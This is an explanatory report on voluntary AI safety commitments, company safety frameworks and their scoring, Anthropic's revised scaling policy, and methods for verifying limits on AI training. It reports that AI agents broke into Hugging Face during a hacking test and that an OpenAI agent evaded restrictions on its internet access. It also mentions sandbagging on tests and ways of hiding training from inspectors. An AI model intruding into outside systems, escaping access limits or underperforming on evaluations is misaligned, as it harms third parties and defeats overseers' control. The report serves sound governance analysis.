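It is also hard to tell how much the commitments changed what companies did. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but this reporting also promotes the models. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that companies might have done much of the promised work anyway. When FedScoop asked all 16 companies in November 2024 whether they would keep the commitments under President Trump, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally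 cancelled the companies' promises.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

Sixteen companies accepted the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one.

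The companies also promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This goes further than anything governments promised in their own declarations. But the companies' approaches may "evolve" as the science develops, as long as the companies explain the changes publicly.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

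METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list originally showed 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA later published a framework, and xAI released its final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The table shows the position in December 2025.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
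| Disputed | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight out of 20.

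None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published a framework, but some companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates had not either. Seventeen Chinese firms have signed similar commitments in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### Publishing a framework and having a strong one

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. Under the Seoul text, companies were to commit to stopping both development and deployment in extreme cases. Going by the lists in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only six of the 12 published frameworks had conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework had no conditions for halting either.

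The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores the 12 documents from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

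Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. G42's framework came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write it, which the study discloses.

Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies can name a risk officer or bring in an auditor without waiting for better science.

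A company may not follow its framework, even if the framework is strong. xAI promised to share the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking ability. The final framework, released a month after the model, no longer contained them.

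The results therefore depend heavily on what assessors count. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on a broader range of conduct, including current harms and how much information they share. The table shows its overall grades alongside the other two sets of scores.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Framework (2025) | Safety Index (July 2026) |
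|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

Microsoft scored 73% in one study and 18% in another. The scores don't contradict each other, because the first study gives a full point for evidence that a practice exists, whereas the second measures how precisely the company has committed itself in advance. Countries scored on the FAO fisheries code did slightly better on rules than on carrying them out. Outsiders can score AI companies' rules but mostly cannot see how the companies carry them out.

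### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for withdrawing its promise. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The EU used similar reasoning when it gave up its lower mackerel quota after three months. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew its promise before it had to make sacrifices to keep it.

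Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help someone make a weapon. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. More capable models would also need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

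Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only in certain circumstances. The conditions in the first three rows of the table are Anthropic's own. The last row covers a case that those conditions leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
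| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise therefore lapses when its lead is small, which is when danger is greatest in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The second row also requires "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, which would be hard to get while companies report mainly on themselves.

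Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the old promise had never been unconditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if others were careless. Since the 2026 change, it starts with looser requirements and tightens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

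Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a well-known promise. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they came to view the new policy more favourably. They thought a company should be honest about its limits rather than maintain a promise it would break under pressure. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

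The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was largely giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

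It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. Its new policy does not repeat the pledge "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks it cannot control. But the Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published them at length. Because this clause lets each company rewrite its own obligations, a company can easily comply with a promise that others would find hard to rely on.

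Reviewers for the Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This weakening began before Anthropic's rewrite, since Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in the 2025 versions they assessed.

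### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work later that year, after some of their models broke into outside organisations during tests. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

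In September an OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would pause most other training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to the Wall Street Journal.

These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop without a law or treaty requiring it. But they followed accidents that had already damaged the companies' reputations, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The August pause also seems to have delayed OpenAI very little, since it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after lifting the hold. Shelving a model that was nearly ready was probably a greater loss. Neither pause shows whether a company would hold back a profitable model because it crossed a threshold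 in the company's framework, while competitors went ahead.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination within the industry and between governments, and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to taking in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

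This promise is easier to judge than a promise to pause in a future emergency, because the evaluators are either there or not. It also better addresses competition between companies, because a company that fears its rivals will cheat on a pause can learn something from evaluators working at those rivals, provided the evaluators are free to report what they see.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. All of these companies except xAI had also accepted the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but were not among the accord's signatories.

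The accord asks for four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises it:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
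- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord's four layers do not include publishing the findings.

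The accord uses stronger verbs than most of the summit declarations. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies are "committed to" the controls whether or not a law requires them. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the latter date.

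Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor as easily as they could check whether it had published a framework before the Paris summit, but judging the audit's quality will be much harder.

### Laws that replace promises

The companies that accepted the White House commitments in 2023 meant to follow them only until rules on the same subjects came into force. Several governments have since made it a legal duty to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

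The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code, as quoted by METR, also requires a developer to set measurable levels of risk in its framework, including at least one that its model has not reached.

California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

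A large developer that never publishes a framework now breaks the law in California, whereas Mistral AI and the others that missed the Seoul deadline risked only a bad grade. These laws also let a regulator demand an explanation from a company that ignores its own thresholds.

The fines may be too small to deter breaches on their own. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a developer, and regulators catch one breach in four. A $1 million fine then costs the developer an average of $250,000 per breach, or 0.5% of the gain. An investigation may hurt the company more than the fine, because customers and investors will hear about it.

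Holding a company to its own commitments also gives it a reason to word them vaguely. A company can be fined for breaking a precise promise to stop training at a certain threshold, but probably not for failing to act on "we may consider stopping". Stelling and colleagues noted that detailed commitments expose companies to legal liability, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation in California. The European code leaves less room for vagueness because it specifies some of what a framework must contain.

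Anthropic now keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, two months before it dropped the pause promise from its voluntary policy. It has revised the voluntary policy several times since, most recently in July 2026. It can probably keep revising it without changing what regulators hold it to.

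## How compliance with AI commitments could be checked

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework or hired an auditor. It is harder to check whether a developer has kept its training runs below a certain size, tested its models before release, protected its model weights or paused some kind of work. Since 2023 researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check these things. A few are ready to use, but many depend on equipment that nobody has yet built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

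### What inspectors would need to know

The size of a training run is the easiest of these to measure, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings with a large power supply.

Inspectors need to know that the model a company releases is the same one it tested before release. They could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, which are short codes that change if any of the weights change. They also need to know that the test results reflect the model's full abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), lists deliberate underperformance in tests ("sandbagging") as an open-ended challenge.

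The security of model weights is harder to confirm, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Outside experts can try to break in, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Checking compliance with a pause means showing that nobody is doing the paused work anywhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has accurately declared its computing and that this computing follows the rules. They must also confirm that there is no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A country could pass every check on its declared computing and still break an agreement at a hidden site.

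### A run that is hard to hide

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) on 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run takes:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The site draws about 150 megawatts if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100, an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. At that rate, the site would draw 100 megawatts.

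Whether this run would break a rule depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and four of them set a ceiling on training. Two have ceilings of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so they would forbid the run. The other two allow runs of up to 10²⁷ operations with a licence, but one of them also limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chips in the example together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so that proposal would also forbid the run. The strictest ceiling, 10²⁴ operations, is in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A 145-day run at that ceiling would need only 200 of these chips and about 0.3 megawatts, so it would be far harder to notice.

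### Chip sales records

Sales records can show who owns enough chips for a large training run. They are useful because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could track each new chip from factory to data centre, much as documents track tuna from vessel to market.

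The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But Epoch has located the facilities for just 15% of the total, because it looked only for large, visible ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the other 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten runs like the one in the example.

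In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could start these checks within about a year. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls, but they could also help monitor an international agreement.

American export records cannot cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips as it tried to build its own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Checking compliance with an agreement would therefore also require access to Chinese production records.

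### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this evidence is weaker for smaller sites.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
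| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but owners can also deliberately make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

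Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts already existed in 2023, so inspectors would need other evidence to pick out those that do AI work.

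Neither source shows what the chips are computing. Satellite images can reveal a 150-megawatt site, but not whether the chips there are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

### How the run becomes harder to see

As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need a sixteenth of the computing after four years. A developer can also divide a run among several sites. The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip and a run of 145 days in every case.

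| Version of the run | Chips in total | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| Original, spread over 20 sites | 100,000 | 5,000 | 7.5 megawatts |
| After four years of better algorithms | 6,250 | 6,250 | 9.4 megawatts |
| Both | 6,250 | about 310 | 0.5 megawatts |

In the last three rows, every site is below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection is reliable. Spreading the work across sites makes satellite images much less useful as evidence, but it affects sales records less because the developer still has to buy as many chips. Better algorithms make both less useful. Sites that train a model together also have to exchange data, which can slow the work. Harack and colleagues assume that the slowdown will be minimal in order to test their proposals under difficult conditions.

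A third change is in how developers use computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Chips generate attempts for much of this time, which looks similar to serving customers. If an agreement limited only the first stage of training, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could comply by using 2 × 10²⁶ on that stage and still use 3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, for the same total as in the example.

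Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. This involves no training, so a rule on training doesn't apply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses part of this gap with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to know what work the chips were doing.

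### Inspecting chips and repeating part of the work

The first detailed plan for checking this came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. It has three steps:

1. At random moments, each chip briefly stops and records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, including the training data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way.
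3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced them.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only some stretches between saved versions of the model. If the results match, they can use the training record to work out how much computing the developer used and what data the model was trained on. Inspectors could therefore also use this method to check compliance with other rules, such as a ban on training certain models on hacking code.

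Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a fraction *q* of all chips took part and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

The 100,000 chips in the example are about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million, so inspectors would need to check about 460 chips to have a 90% chance of catching the run. For the version with 6,250 chips, they would need to check about 7,400. These figures assume that every chip keeps an accurate log and that inspectors can choose from a complete list of chips.

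Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips within a month of its end. The world now has about twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, so about twice as many inspectors would be needed if his other assumptions held. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

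The plan also has technical gaps, many of which Shavit acknowledged. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can tamper with a chip, so inspectors would have to look for damage as well as read the log. Climate models and other scientific programs run on the same chips, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell them from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

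Repeating part of a training run may not produce exactly the same result, so inspectors must decide how large a difference to accept. If they are too strict, they will accuse honest developers, but if they are too lenient, they may miss a false record.

### Sensors and features built into chips

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to monitor chips from outside. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through and compare it with the declared work. Alternatively, sensors could measure physical signals such as power use, so that inspectors can estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Some versions would work with existing chips, but researchers still have to develop suitable devices, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable ways to interpret the data.

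Features inside the chips could give more exact evidence. A chip could block unapproved software or produce a signed record of its computations. Many chips already have some features of this kind to protect customers' data, but states would need much stronger assurance that the manufacturer had not left a hidden way around them. States might also have to replace insecure chips.

Some proposals would also let an authority disable chips remotely. This would enforce a limit as well as check it, but whoever held that power could use it for blackmail or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

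### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can notice things that sensors can't detect, such as a plan to release a model despite a bad test result. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to allow resident evaluators, who work at the company with continuing access to its systems. The basic arrangement is familiar from nuclear power. The United States has had full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

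An evaluator with an employee's access could see a model cross a danger threshold during training, months before its release. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules don't give an independent outsider a continuing role inside a developer, according to an interview in The Indian Express, *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Evaluators can only report on the work a company shows them, so they would miss a hidden project.

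Whistleblowers could expose such a project. Baker and colleagues consider protected reporting channels ready to use because they need no new technology. Scher points to an American programme that pays financial whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an international agreement, Scher suggests that governments also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

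The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each employee who knew had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with 50 employees and 18% with ten. In practice their decisions are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff or threaten all of them at once. Whistleblowing therefore probably works better against companies in open societies than against a secret state project.

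Inspectors could also interview staff, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to do. The answers may be untrue, and lie detectors are a poor solution because scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

### Checking a pause

A complete shutdown of a known data centre is the easiest pause to check, because inspectors can cut the power and monitor that it stays off. A partial pause, like OpenAI's in 2026, is harder to check because the chips keep running and inspectors have to find out what they are being used for.

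A pause in research would be even harder to check. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight such chips would fit in an ordinary office, and Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers need much more computing to learn which ones work in large models. These larger experiments are easier to detect than the small ones. Relatively few people, perhaps tens of thousands, have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guessed that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but called this figure speculative.

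Scher lists 28 measures that could help check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, reviews of companies' code and short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, so a similar right in an AI agreement would not guarantee that governments would risk a confrontation by using it.

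If AI systems take over most of the research, it will become harder to find, because a system can be copied in moments and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers. But people would object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspector who can confirm what a developer is doing may also be able to steal its methods or model weights. States would be especially reluctant to expose AI systems that their armies or intelligence agencies use. Soviet negotiators similarly feared that inspections for nuclear tests could be used for spying.

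Arms control offers one way to limit what inspectors learn. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable physical measurement can reveal a harmful AI system in advance.

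With AI, inspectors would need a computer that examines the secret material and reports only whether that material follows the rules. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where neither can secretly copy the other's data. A developer could submit its training record there, and the other side would receive only the result. Shavit suggests that owners could remove the parts that store data from selected chips and send the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre.

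Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. A monitoring device that can read the traffic between chips could be used for espionage if its maker had hidden a transmitter or a flaw in it. If the country under inspection makes the device, the other side may suspect that it gives false results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The record would be evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need another method to decide whether that use was allowed.

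Open designs could let experts from both countries examine the same verification equipment, and each side could take some devices apart. This would take time, because engineers have to design the equipment, let hostile experts try to defeat it, manufacture it and install it in data centres already in use. A rushed system could leak secrets to one side while failing to detect violations by the other.

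### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues are among the optimists. In 2025, they rated several kinds of agreement, first as if states had adopted them immediately and then as if states had adopted them after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Can states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
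| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The limits on training discussed here belong in the fourth row, so on this estimate states could verify them by about 2030 if serious work had started in 2025. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human control of military decisions belongs in the last row. Checking it might require examining the other side's weapons, which few armies would allow.

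Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about verification in the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence: chip features, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. But they warn that cheats can probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

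*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, found that most of the mechanisms that would matter most for a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those ready for use have limited value for a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn that very capable AI systems might help a cheating party defeat the checks, so equipment that works against today's attackers could fail later.

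The optimists and sceptics partly answer different questions. Harack and colleagues ask what states could build with enough effort, while the 2026 review covers what is available now. The two sides would disagree more about hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known chips will remain possible as training needs less computing, but that finding unknown chips will become the weak point. Five years of work on sensors would do little to help find them, because inspectors can only install sensors at sites they know about.

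Early chip records are especially valuable. If states register new chips as factories make them, fewer will go missing, and inspectors will need to search mainly for older ones. Millions more chips may be in use without a reliable record of their location if states wait for perfect monitoring equipment.

### Trials so far

States don't appear to have announced a joint trial of equipment for verifying limits on AI. The closest work is still in laboratories. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 draws can reveal what the chip is doing. It measured the current during training, serving users and work unrelated to AI, and also when training was hidden within what the operator had declared as serving. A test on this scale can't show whether the method would work across 100,000 chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

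The measuring equipment came from Amodo Design, which has a commercial interest in verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Such support could pay for larger trials, but the request did not commit any company to accept monitoring.

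Companies have made more progress on using auditors than on using sensors. Under the White House accord of September 2026, independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. That assessment would not by itself show whether a company has exceeded a limit on training or kept a promise to pause. A model could work exactly as intended even if the company trained it with ten times the permitted amount of computing.

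Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China still had no working incident channel and relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Their plan to share testing methods would help both governments measure the same danger, but neither would know whether the other had run the tests on its most capable model.

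Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) compares checks based on human oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. It recommends research that both countries could trust and says that practical arrangements would need more testing, involving governments and companies.
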